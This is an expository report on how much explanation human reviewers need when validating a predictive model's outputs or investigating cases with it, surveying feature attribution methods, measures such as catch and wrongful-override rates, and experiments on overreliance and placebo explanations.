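# How much explanation human reviewers need when checking a model's outputs and when investigating cases with it

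## Two jobs reviewers do with a model

A predictive model is a program that learns patterns from past cases and uses them to produce a score, label or other answer for a new one. Banks use such models to flag card payments that may be fraudulent, hospitals use them to read scans, and public agencies use them to pick out people or buildings that need attention. In most of these settings, a human reviewer sees the case together with the model's output and makes the final decision. Developers often attach an explanation to the output to help the reviewer, and a research field called explainable AI studies these explanations. How much explanation a reviewer needs depends a good deal on what the reviewer has to produce.

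A reviewer who is validating decides whether the model's answer is right and overrides it if it is wrong. For example, a radiologist may receive a scan already marked "no tumour" and either sign it off or refuse to. A reviewer who is investigating works out what happened in a case, what is wrong, or what to do about it. An insurance investigator may open a claim because the model gave it a high score, then phone the garage and compare the photographs. The score is one lead among several, and the final report may never mention it.

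The computer scientist Tim Miller makes a similar distinction in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), between judging the world and judging the tool. A doctor judges the world when weighing which diseases might explain a patient's symptoms, and judges the tool when weighing which inputs and computations led to a machine's diagnosis. Miller argues that decision makers do both, and this holds for each of the two jobs. A validator can check a model's answer by working the case out from scratch, and an investigator needs some idea of how far to trust a score before spending a week on the case.

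Real jobs lie on a scale between validating and investigating. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) sorts studies by an older list of ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything. Many explanation studies are at level four, where the computer suggests one option and the user agrees or disagrees, which is almost entirely validating. At level three, the computer narrows the options to a few and the user has to compare them, which takes some knowledge of the case.

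Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, and some of their examples fall further along the scale. Bank representatives who tell a customer that a model has refused a loan have to give a reason, and they also want to know what would change the refusal to an approval. An engineer whose model flags an oil pump as faulty has to justify the cost of stopping it, so the engineer needs to know which factor made the pump fail. At the far end, a data scientist at a social media company built a model to predict which users come back, mainly to learn what is associated with their return, and the individual predictions hardly mattered. A single case can also move along the scale, for example when a validator who can't reach a verdict starts making phone calls.

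### Five uses of an explanation in public policy

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University drew on more than a hundred projects to identify five uses for explanations. Their taxonomy distinguishes checking a model's outputs from investigating cases with it.

| Use | Who uses the explanation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
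| Debugging the model | Developers | Find errors in the model or its data |
| Trust and adoption | Policymakers, regulators, front-line staff | Judge whether the model's overall reasoning is sound enough to use |
| Whether to intervene | Front-line staff | Tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones |
| How to intervene | Front-line staff | Choose a suitable intervention from the factors behind the risk |
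| Recourse | People affected by the decision | Contest it, or learn what to change |

Their running example is an early-intervention system for police. The model ranks serving officers by their risk of an adverse incident, such as unjustified use of force, over the next 12 months. It uses dispatch records, traffic stops, arrests, citizens' reports of crimes and personnel files. The length of the list depends on how many officers the department can offer counselling, training or changed duties.

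The internal affairs division first has to decide whether to intervene with each officer the model flags. Many flags will be wrong because the model is predicting something rare. Amarasinghe and colleagues illustrate this with lead hazards in homes. If 5% of households have a hazard, a model that is right about 30% of the homes it flags finds hazards six times as often as random inspection, but is still wrong about the other 70%. For this job, the explanation should help reviewers spot unreliable predictions. If an officer's score rests mostly on a change in how the precinct codes its paperwork, which has no sensible connection with misconduct, internal affairs has grounds to override the flag.

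Once the division accepts a flag, it has to choose how to intervene, and a risk score alone is little help. A student at risk of not graduating may be failing one course, being bullied or unable to get to school, and each problem calls for a different remedy. The explanation should now point to the factors behind the risk. In the police example, it shows that the types of dispatch an officer has recently handled contribute heavily to the score. That gives someone a lead to check in the records, where they find that the officer has regularly gone to high-stress scenes. Reassigning the officer, or assigning calmer dispatches after a run of hard ones, then becomes a plausible remedy.

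Deciding whether to intervene is close to validating, but not the same. Internal affairs staff can't check whether an incident will happen next year, so they can only judge whether the prediction is credible now. Even if the department believes the prediction, it may have nothing useful to offer.

Choosing how to intervene is only part of investigating, because it begins after someone has accepted the flag. A fraud investigator or safety inspector often has to gather evidence about the case to establish whether anything is wrong. That work would fall under "whether" in the taxonomy, but it counts as investigating if we classify by what the reviewer must produce. The other three uses fall outside both jobs, since debugging and adoption concern the model as a whole and recourse is for the person affected by the decision. The taxonomy is based on its creators' working experience. It describes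 what explanations should do for each user, and experiments are needed to test whether they do it.

### Simple models, complex models and feature attributions

The explanation a reviewer can get depends on the model. A person can read the whole calculation of a simple model, such as a short decision tree, a list of rules or a formula with a few inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Complex models are too large to read. They include neural networks and tree ensembles, which combine the results of many decision trees. Size matters more than type, since Hong and colleagues point out that a tree with very many nodes or a formula with very many variables is also too hard to read. Complex models are often more accurate, though how often and by how much is disputed.

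For a complex model, reviewers have to make do with an explanation that someone computes after the fact. The commonest kind is a feature attribution: a list or picture showing how much each part of the input pushed the output up or down. Take an invented card payment. The bank's model gives the average payment a fraud score of 420 and gives this one 560. The attribution lists +90 for a mismatch between billing and delivery address, +70 for a new account and −20 for a device the bank already knows. The contributions account for the whole gap:

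420 + 90 + 70 − 20 = 560

These numbers follow the logic of SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee introduced. SHAP starts from the average output, reveals the case's features one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected output. That amount can depend on the order. Suppose the address mismatch adds 60 points if it comes first but 120 if it comes after the new account, because the two are more suspicious together than separately. The new account adds 40 if it comes first and 100 if it comes second. SHAP averages over all orders, which gives 90 for the mismatch and 70 for the new account. So the +90 is partly about the address and partly about the combination, and the list does not show the split.

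Another common method, LIME, switches features of the case on and off, records the model's output for each variant, and fits a simple formula to the results, with the variants closest to the original counting most. The weights in that formula are the attribution. For images, the attribution is usually a heatmap, which colours each region by its influence on the output. A heatmap on a chest scan shows where the influential pixels are, but the radiologist has to work out what is there. Many heatmap methods produce values that do not add up to the output as SHAP's do.

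Every attribution of this kind is relative to a reference point, which in the invented case is the average payment. If the bank instead compared the same payment with other flagged payments, averaging, say, 600, the contributions would sum to −40, and the list would explain why the payment looks less suspicious than those others. Both lists would be correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites work in which changing the reference reversed the sign of most features' contributions for the same model and input. Methods also disagree with one another. The paper reports a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Some methods have a more serious problem, such as guided backpropagation, which produces heatmaps that don't change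 substantially when researchers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, and so fails a basic check.

Even a faithful attribution describes the model, not the causes of the outcome. The +70 for a new account means that the account being new raised this model's score by 70. It does not mean that new accounts cause fraud or that this payment is fraudulent. The attributions add up to the score even when the score is wrong.

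An example in *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows how much a feature's contribution to a prediction can differ from its effect on the patient. A model predicts diabetes from features that include carbohydrate intake and a glucose reading. High carbohydrate intake gets a negative contribution because a big meal can explain a high glucose reading in someone without diabetes. A doctor who read the contributions as causes would conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. This danger is greater for investigators, who want to know about the patient, than for validators, who are checking the model that the attribution describes. The police example carries the same risk, because heavy weight on dispatch type does not prove that calmer dispatches would prevent an incident. Amarasinghe and colleagues caution that such explanations are not truly causal.

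### Measuring what reviewers do

Two rates capture most of how well a reviewer validates a model's answers. The catch rate is the share of the model's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Overreliance means accepting the model's answer when it is wrong. With yes-or-no answers, every wrong answer the reviewer fails to correct is a case of overreliance. With several options, the reviewer may instead replace one wrong answer with another.

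Either rate misleads on its own. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 85 are right. One reviewer corrects 6 of the 15 errors and spoils 4 of the right answers, which leaves 87 right. A more suspicious colleague corrects 12 errors, twice as many, but spoils 17 right answers and ends with 80, which is worse than accepting everything. In general, if the model is right in a share *a* of cases, the catch rate is *c* and the wrongful override rate is *w*, the share of correct final answers is

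*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The reviewer improves on the model only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*, where *a* is the model's accuracy, *c* is the reviewer's catch rate and *w* is the wrongful override rate. At 85% accuracy, the catch rate has to be almost six times the wrongful override rate. On a list like the one for lead hazards, where only 30% of flags are right, the reviewer can improve on the model even with a catch rate less than half the wrongful override rate. This arithmetic treats a missed lead hazard and a wasted inspection as equally serious, which they surely are not.

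Not all published studies report these rates. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. The most common measure, used in 16 of the experiments, was the accuracy of the final decision. Neither accuracy alone nor how often the reviewer agrees with the model distinguishes a discerning reviewer from one who copies a good model. Trust ratings don't either, because people can trust a system highly and accept its mistakes.

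In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants gave an answer before they saw the model's. This lets researchers tell whether the advice changed anyone's mind, and some count overreliance only where a participant abandons a correct first answer. But it makes people work on the case before they validate, whereas many validators at work see the model's answer straight away. Ziadeh and Knoche cite evidence that people rely on a model more when its recommendation comes first, so these experiments may make reviewers look more independent than they are at work. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were lay people or online crowd workers.

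Investigating needs different measures from checking, such as whether the finding was correct, how long it took, and whether the action that followed helped. A catch rate can't score the finding that an officer has had too many high-stress dispatches, for example. Forward simulation, a test in which people predict what the model will output, measures how well they understand the model. A person could pass it without being able to tell when the model is wrong.

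The incremental effect of an explanation is the difference in results between reviewers who see the output with the explanation and reviewers who see the output alone. However results are measured, this difference is what bears on how much explanation people need. Suppose reviewers with only the case file are right 70% of the time, and reviewers who also get a score and an explanation are right 82% of the time. Nobody can tell whether the explanation contributed to the 12-point gain without a third group that gets the case file and the score but no explanation. If that group also reached 82%, the explanation added nothing, and if it reached 85%, the explanation made reviewers less accurate.

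*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes research that asks only whether a person and AI together do better than the person alone. That comparison can show the combined value of the output and the explanation, but not the value of the explanation itself. Measuring that requires a group that sees the output alone, which experiments with professional fraud analysts have included. Some researchers add a group that sees a placebo explanation, one that is random or irrelevant. If the placebo works as well as the real explanation, the benefit came from having something to look at rather than from the content.

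## What an explanation can add, in theory

For a validator, an explanation matters because it can change the catch rate *c* and the wrongful override rate *w*. Together with the model's accuracy *a*, these determine the joint accuracy of reviewer and model, *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, as in the previous section. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time, and a reviewer who sees only its answers catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the right answers. Joint accuracy is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.8525, barely better than the model alone. If an explanation doubles the catch rate to 60% and changes nothing else, joint accuracy rises to 0.8975. But the explanation may just make the reviewer more suspicious of every answer. If the wrongful override rate also doubles, to 10%, joint accuracy is 0.855, only 0.0025 higher than without the explanation.

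In general, an explanation raises joint accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × (rise in *c*) > *a* × (rise in *w*)

At 85% accuracy, the catch rate has to rise by at least 5.7 points to offset each extra point on the wrongful override rate. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as overriding a right answer, a rise of 0.57 points is enough.

An explanation can also raise accuracy without making anyone better at spotting errors. Suppose it makes the first reviewer more trusting, so that the catch rate falls from 30% to 20% and the wrongful override rate from 5% to 2%. Joint accuracy rises by a point, to 0.863, although more of the model's errors get through. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from AI that combines several kinds of input, written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode 40.0%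 of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The gain therefore came from following right advice more often, and the paper warns against taking it as evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong.

### Catch rates and overrides in seven clinical studies

Counts in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) show how much the wrongful override rate matters in practice. In one study, 12 radiologists classified knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They caught 66% of its errors but overrode 20% of its right answers, so their final accuracy was 77%, lower than the AI's alone. In another, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colon lesions from video with an AI that was right 73% of the time. They caught only 42% of its errors but overrode just 5% of its right answers,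 and their final accuracy was 80%, higher than both the AI's and their own unaided 77%.

Clinicians using the AI did worse than the AI alone in four of the seven studies, and in all four the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong model makes people less willing to correct it. But judging by their counts, the problem seems to be that clinicians stuck to their own wrong answers. Radiologists who began with the right answer kept it 202 times out of 223 when the AI was wrong, but they also kept a wrong answer 238 times out of 284 when the AI was right. The pattern is the same but weaker in the other three studies. To help these clinicians, an explanation would mostly have to make them notice their own mistakes. They had all committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more stubborn than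 validators who see the model's answer first.

### When the reviewer can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a reviewer to the extent that it lets them check the answer. Some problems, such as sudoku, are hard to solve but easy to check. If an explanation lets the reviewer check the model's answer without solving the problem themselves, errors become easy to find. Otherwise, the reviewer must either trust the model blindly or work the case out alone, and neither policy can do better than the model or the reviewer, whichever is better alone. Similarly, psychologists have found that a group working on a maths puzzle needs only one member with the right answer, as long as that member can demonstrate it to the rest.

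To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 decision tasks from 25 published papers. For each task, they asked whether the explanation allowed checking, and whether the person and model together did better than either alone.

| Explanation allows checking? | Together better than either alone? | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Reoffending, income, fraud, sepsis treatment |
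| No | Yes, but also without the explanation | 3 | Sentiment of reviews, logic questions, image classification |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Mazes, trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia |

Of the 21 failures, 19 involved feature attributions or heatmaps. I read the table as an illustration of the theory rather than a test of it, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, after the studies' results were out. The standard for success is also demanding. An explanation that raises reviewers' scores from 60% to 70% counts as a failure if the model alone scores 85%.

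The argument works best on a maze. The model's answer is that a route to the exit exists, and the explanation is a line drawn through the maze. The reviewer can quickly check whether the line crosses a wall, which is why Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes for their experiments on overreliance. This check can confirm the answer but can't refute it, because another route may exist even if the line crosses a wall. If the question is instead which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit is little help. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest routes to all three would fix this.

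A quoted passage can help a reviewer check an answer as well as a maze path can. Suppose a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. If the source is trustworthy, the reviewer only has to read that sentence.

Highlighting works much less well on a film review that the model has wrongly labelled positive. In Fok and Weld's example, the reviewer praises the special effects and the theme, then ends by calling the film terrible. Highlights on the praise would look reasonable. To catch the error, someone has to read the whole review, just as they would without the explanation. A list of contributions to a fraud score has the same weakness. It may show +90 for a mismatch between the billing and delivery addresses, but many honest customers have presents delivered to someone else's address. *Show me the evidence*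 (2026) cites research on fact-checking in which attributions did little to help people judge claims and could lead them to follow advice that was demonstrably wrong.

Attributions do sometimes expose a bad answer. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and the heatmap lights up a mark outside the lung, the radiologist has good reason for doubt. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps overall:

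- Models often go wrong for plausible reasons, so the explanation of an error looks normal.
- A model can be right for a bad reason, so a reviewer who rejects every odd explanation will also throw out right answers.

When a task has more than two possible answers, spotting a wrong answer doesn't reveal the correct one. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 possible labels and a model that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let anyone tell perfectly whether it is right. After rejecting a wrong label, people must still find the right one on their own, so a person who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% with this model, and one who is 50% accurate reaches 55%.

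Some answers can't be checked when the reviewer has to decide. If two loan applicants look identical on paper and only one later defaults, it seems unfair to count the same decision as overreliance in one case and good judgement in the other. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the reviewer relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the model or their own judgement. Jessica Hullman (2023) raises the same objection in a blog post. Catch rates are still useful as averages over many cases, but a single missed error is weak evidence that the reviewer was careless.

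#### Written justifications from language models

One small study found no sign that a language model's fluent explanations help people check its answers, though prose might seem easier to check than a list of numbers. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a model's answers to competition maths problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. With about 150 judgements in each condition, that difference could easily be chance.

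For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters. The researchers scored justifications by how often the raters reached the right verdict, giving equal weight to right and wrong answers and to cases that were easy or hard to judge without the justification. Chance is 0.5. The most accurate models tended to get some of the lowest scores, mainly because their wrong answers came with convincing justifications. Rewriting the justifications more clearly did not reliably help.

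Two methods did help, and both brought in information from outside the original justification. For maths, a model compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out disagreements. This raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and flagged the doubtful ones, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09.

#### What this implies for simple models

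A person can read every line of a short rule list for predicting reoffending and still not know whether a particular defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld therefore think an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning hardly matters for a single decision. If they are right, a simple model should help reviewers check its outputs little more than an equally accurate complex one would. Reading the calculation may still help people learn over time where the model tends to fail.

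### The most an explanation could add

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to model an ideal reviewer who knows exactly how the facts in a case file relate to the outcome. An explanation is a function of the file and the model's output, so this reviewer could already work out everything in it. They prove that it does not improve the ideal reviewer's expected performance. Real people can benefit from an explanation only because they don't extract all the useful information from the file.

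This makes it possible to estimate a ceiling before showing the explanation to anyone. Researchers need past cases with known outcomes, a list of the actions open to the reviewer, and a payoff for each action under each outcome. They then calculate three quantities:

1. The value of the file is the ideal reviewer's average payoff minus the payoff from the best single action for every case. An explanation can't be expected to help much if this is small.
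2. The part people miss is the ideal reviewer's payoff minus the best payoff someone could get from knowing only the decisions people make without the explanation.
3. The actual effect is the incremental effect of the explanation, which takes an experiment to measure.

Suppose 60% of a batch of payments are honest. A reviewer who calls all of them honest is right 60% of the time, and an ideal reader of the files would be right 90% of the time, so reading the files can add at most 30 percentage points. If reviewers already reach 82% without an explanation, an explanation can add at most 8 points. One that adds 2 points achieves a quarter of the possible gain.

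Every scan or piece of free text is unique, so an ideal reviewer who had memorised the data would look perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and testing the estimate on held-back cases. In a demonstration with chest X-rays and a biopsy decision, the file was worth about a quarter of the baseline payoff. SHAP and LIME attributions alone provided little of that value, and less than similar past cases did.

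They also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value in the text, which left plenty of room for explanations to help. Heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But heatmaps over random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges for real and random heatmaps overlap, so much of the benefit may not have come from which words were highlighted. Fok and Weld list this same experiment as a failure because people with the model's help did not beat the model alone.

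In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. With one exception, the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already captured. The effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues point out that a small pilot without explanations would have predicted this.

They also reject the claim that a useful explanation has to let people verify the answer. A warning that a model is generally unreliable doesn't verify its answer in a particular case, but it may lead a reviewer to make better use of what they know. This seems logically right, but the fake-review experiment supports it less than it first appears to, because it is hard to say what people got from random highlights.

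### What the reviewer already knows

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that when an explanation adds no new facts, it can help reviewers detect errors only if they bring their own knowledge of the task. They prove that without such knowledge, an explanation derived only from the model can help people predict the model's answer but not judge whether that answer is right. The proof assumes that the model's answer already makes the best use of what the model has learned.

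Their example is an alien who sorts news articles without understanding any human language. Highlighting the word "basketball" can teach the alien that the model links this string of symbols with the sports section. But it can't show that the link makes sense, so the alien's best policy is to accept every answer.

A reviewer can check an explanation against two kinds of knowledge. The first is relevance, or which factors should count. For example, the reviewer may know that a defendant's race should not count in a prediction of reoffending. The second is mechanism, or how a factor should affect the prediction, such as whether more education should raise or lower it. If the explanation conflicts with either, the reviewer has a reason to suspect an error.

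But the reviewer's knowledge can be wrong. In a set of reviews of Chicago hotels, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The word was a useful clue because people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood, but most people would dismiss it as silly. A reviewer who overrode the model because of that word would often have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

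Chen and colleagues tested part of this with 242 online participants, who guessed from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers made up the model's predictions and explanations. Participants agreed with the model 71% of the time when the screen showed the two facts as "feature A" and "feature B", and 54% when it showed their real names. Among 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both, agreement with a set of predictions was 91% when the explanation pointed to education and 84% when it pointed to age. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy. People accept an answer more readily when the explanation fits their beliefs, but this improves decisions only if explanations fit those beliefs less often when the model is wrong.

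The theory also implies that someone with perfect knowledge of a task gains nothing from an explanation, because they see any error as soon as they see the answer. But it doesn't account for effort. Most people can solve a maze eventually, and a line showing the route still saves them time. I therefore think explanations are most likely to help reviewers who can recognise a right answer but would find it slow or difficult to produce one.

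### Explanations as leads for an investigator

A validator usually has a fixed file, while an investigator can add to it and can use an attribution to decide what to check next. The +90 for an address mismatch gives the investigator a reason to ring the customer, though it does not show that the payment is fraudulent. If the customer recognises the address, the investigator may be able to close the case in five minutes, and the attribution will have been useful even though the score was wrong.

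Fok and Weld limit their argument to accepting or rejecting a recommendation, and they acknowledge that explanations may be better suited to other uses, such as discovering new knowledge. For investigations, their test would be whether the investigator can check the lead, rather than the score, with little effort. The upper limit that Guo and colleagues calculate would also change, because a lead can bring in evidence that was not in the file. The value of the attribution is then the value of the evidence the investigator would otherwise have missed, minus the time spent on false leads.

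Suppose a case has ten records, one of which settles it, and an investigator has time to read three. A novice who picks three at random finds the deciding record 30% of the time. If the three records the attribution ranks highest include it in half of all cases, reading those three raises the novice's rate to 50%. An experienced investigator who already finds it 60% of the time would do worse by reading those three instead. So the same attribution can help a novice and hinder an expert, even if it describes the model perfectly.

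Knowledge of the task matters for investigators too, since a lead is useful only to someone who knows what it might mean. But investigators can also gain knowledge from an explanation. Someone who asks why "Chicago" predicts fake reviews may learn something about how people invent stories, and Chen and colleagues regard this as a second way explanations can help. The new idea still needs testing, because the model may have picked up a quirk of the data.

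Faithfulness probably matters more for investigating than for validating, because an investigator who follows an attribution that misdescribes the model will look in the wrong place. Hullman reports a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike Luxburg about a version of SHAP that also lists contributions from pairs, triples and larger groups of features. It recovers the model faithfully once the groups are as large as the largest set of features that interact. Single features may be enough for a simple model, but the list for a neural network could be far too long to read, and the usual summary, which gives one number per feature, averages over all those combinations. Simple models may therefore have an advantage for investigators. If a payment looks suspicious because a new account and an odd address occur together, a simple model could show that rule directly, though the rule would still describe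 the model and not what happened.

People may also look at the explanation instead of the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eyes of people deciding whether to accept an AI's suggestions for a shift plan. Explanations drew their gaze away from the plan and seemed to replace independent checking. People liked the explanations, but they accepted about as many suggestions as they did without them and were no more confident. This study was about validating outputs. The problem would be worse for an investigator, whose job depends on looking beyond the model's output.

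Giving people the evidence itself may be more useful than an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as their most useful source of information, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong and whether or not they saw an explanation. What participants said helped them may differ from what made them more accurate.

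### Whether a reliable model needs explaining

Some philosophers argue that if a model is reliable enough, nobody needs an explanation of its answers. Buijsman (2026) sets out their case before replying to it in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Alex London points out that doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody understands. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed. Durán and Jongsma say that a doctor can be justified in trusting a result because a reliable process produced it. By reliable they mean more than a good test score. A model that rated criminality from faces would not count as reliable even if it scored well, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality.

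*Justifiability and AI* (2026) similarly separates the reasons that actually produced a model's decision from the reasons that support it, and argues that people can trust a model based on good supporting reasons alone.

The formula for joint accuracy gives this view some support for validating. A reviewer can raise accuracy above the model's own by at most 1 − *a*. For a model that is right 99% of the time, that is one percentage point, and the reviewer adds anything only if the catch rate is more than 99 times the wrongful override rate. Few people could manage that, with or without an explanation. The argument is much weaker for investigating, because an engineer who gets a highly reliable warning that a pump will fail still has to find out which part to replace.

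Buijsman's main reply is that a model's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. He cites an experiment in which people stuck to their own answer in 72% of their disagreements with a model that was 86% accurate. In another experiment, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, and the recruiters given an 85% accurate model did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. He adds that people need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it, and that developers need to know them to fix repeated mistakes.

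These studies show that people can make poor use of an accurate model, but not that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman admits that the usual attributions have improved decisions little or not at all. He replies that they didn't improve people's understanding of the model either, so those studies provide little evidence about what real understanding would do. That is fair, but the case for explanations then rests mainly on a few experiments with explanations designed to make checking easier. He also concedes that if an opaque model still leads to better results in practice, his argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

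He proposes changing the reviewer's job. He describes a sepsis system that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best narrow them down, without giving a verdict. The doctor then bases the diagnosis on test results, which doctors already know how to interpret. In this report's terms, the doctor changes from a validator to an investigator. The doctor can defend the diagnosis without understanding the model, but may still want to know why it suggested one test ahead of another.

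Buijsman also describes a health insurer whose model automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. Employees examine the rest without help from the model and pay many of them. They don't need an explanation of the score, because they never have to decide whether to accept it.

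## Laboratory experiments on catching a model's errors

If the theory is right, an explanation helps a validator mainly when it makes a wrong answer easier to spot. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same cases and model answers and randomly choosing who also sees an explanation, which isolates the effect of adding it. Most participants in the experiments below were online crowd workers, and most were validating model outputs.

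The result depends heavily on what the explanation looks like when the model is wrong. In many of these experiments, the researchers wrote or simulated the explanations themselves, so they decided how visible the errors would be.

### The pattern by 2022

The best-known early result is unfavorable to explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose cases where the model was about as accurate as people, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. A comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw explanations in the form of highlighted phrases or short written arguments.

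Adding explanations to the model's answer and confidence did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy on beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when the model also highlighted the words behind its answer. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. But on book reviews, people who saw explanations did 5% better on the model's errors, perhaps because most people could see those errors anyway.

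For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer option, matching the tone and length of the genuine explanations. A wrong answer therefore came with a plausible-looking argument, which seems unlikely to help anyone reject the answer.

Explaining predictions with rules worked no better than highlights. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, asked 300 people to predict either someone's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. The model was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending. Some participants also saw an "anchor", a short if-then rule that is enough to determine the model's prediction almost regardless of the other facts. Seeing the rule made no significant difference to participants' accuracy on either task. Participants followed right predictions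 more often than wrong ones, but the rule did not significantly increase that difference.

#### Placebo explanations

Two experiments from 2020 tested whether the content of an explanation matters. In Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Everyone who had the model's help saw predictions from the same model, but the heatmaps meant to explain those predictions varied. Some came from that model, some came from a second model trained to pick up misleading background cues, and some were random blobs away from the face.

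| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Photograph and prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction with the model's real heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction with a heatmap from the misled model | 8.5 |
| Prediction with a random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Prediction from an AI called "Pat", no heatmap | 8.0 |

Seeing the model's age predictions helped people guess ages, but the differences between the heatmaps were not statistically significant. Giving the model a name and a picture worked as well as explaining it. Predictions tended to help people whose own guesses were poor, and could do harm when the person was accurate and the model was not. Heatmap quality made no significant difference in either case. Bad heatmaps did not significantly reduce agreement with the model, even when its prediction was far off. People rated the random heatmaps 4.71 out of 7 for being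 clear and reasonable, compared with 5.37 for the real ones. One participant noticed that the model had located the face poorly, but accepted its predictions because the ages sounded mostly right.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people feature attributions for two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings and asked which model would be more accurate in practice. Participants chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP attributions and 54.8% with random ones. On a version of the data with fewer features, the figures were 52.6% and 49.5%, both close to chance.

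People shown random attributions, the placebo, may have done better than chance by picking the model with the lower error on the screen, despite instructions not to. That shortcut would have been right in 6 of 10 cases on the fuller data. On those data, people scored 69.5% with SHAP and 60.2% with the placebo, so SHAP's result would look much more impressive without the placebo group. But choosing between models is closer to auditing than to validating, so this is weak evidence about whether attributions help people catch a particular wrong answer.

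#### When checking is cheaper than solving

The main exception to these disappointing results is a set of five maze experiments with 731 participants, reported by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. On this account, earlier explanations failed because checking them took about as much work as doing the task.

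To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a right answer is worth 100 points to a participant and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer without checking then earns 80 points on average. Solving a hard maze takes effort that feels like losing 30 points, which leaves 70. If the AI highlights its route, tracing it feels like losing only 5 points. In the 20% of cases where the route turns out to be impossible, the participant still has to solve the maze, which subtracts another 6 points on average. Checking therefore leaves 89 points and becomes the best choice.

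Solving an easy maze might take away 5 points and tracing the route 4. Participants would then average 95 points whether they solve the maze themselves or trace the route first and solve the maze only when the route fails. The explanation doesn't help, because they would do the work with or without it.

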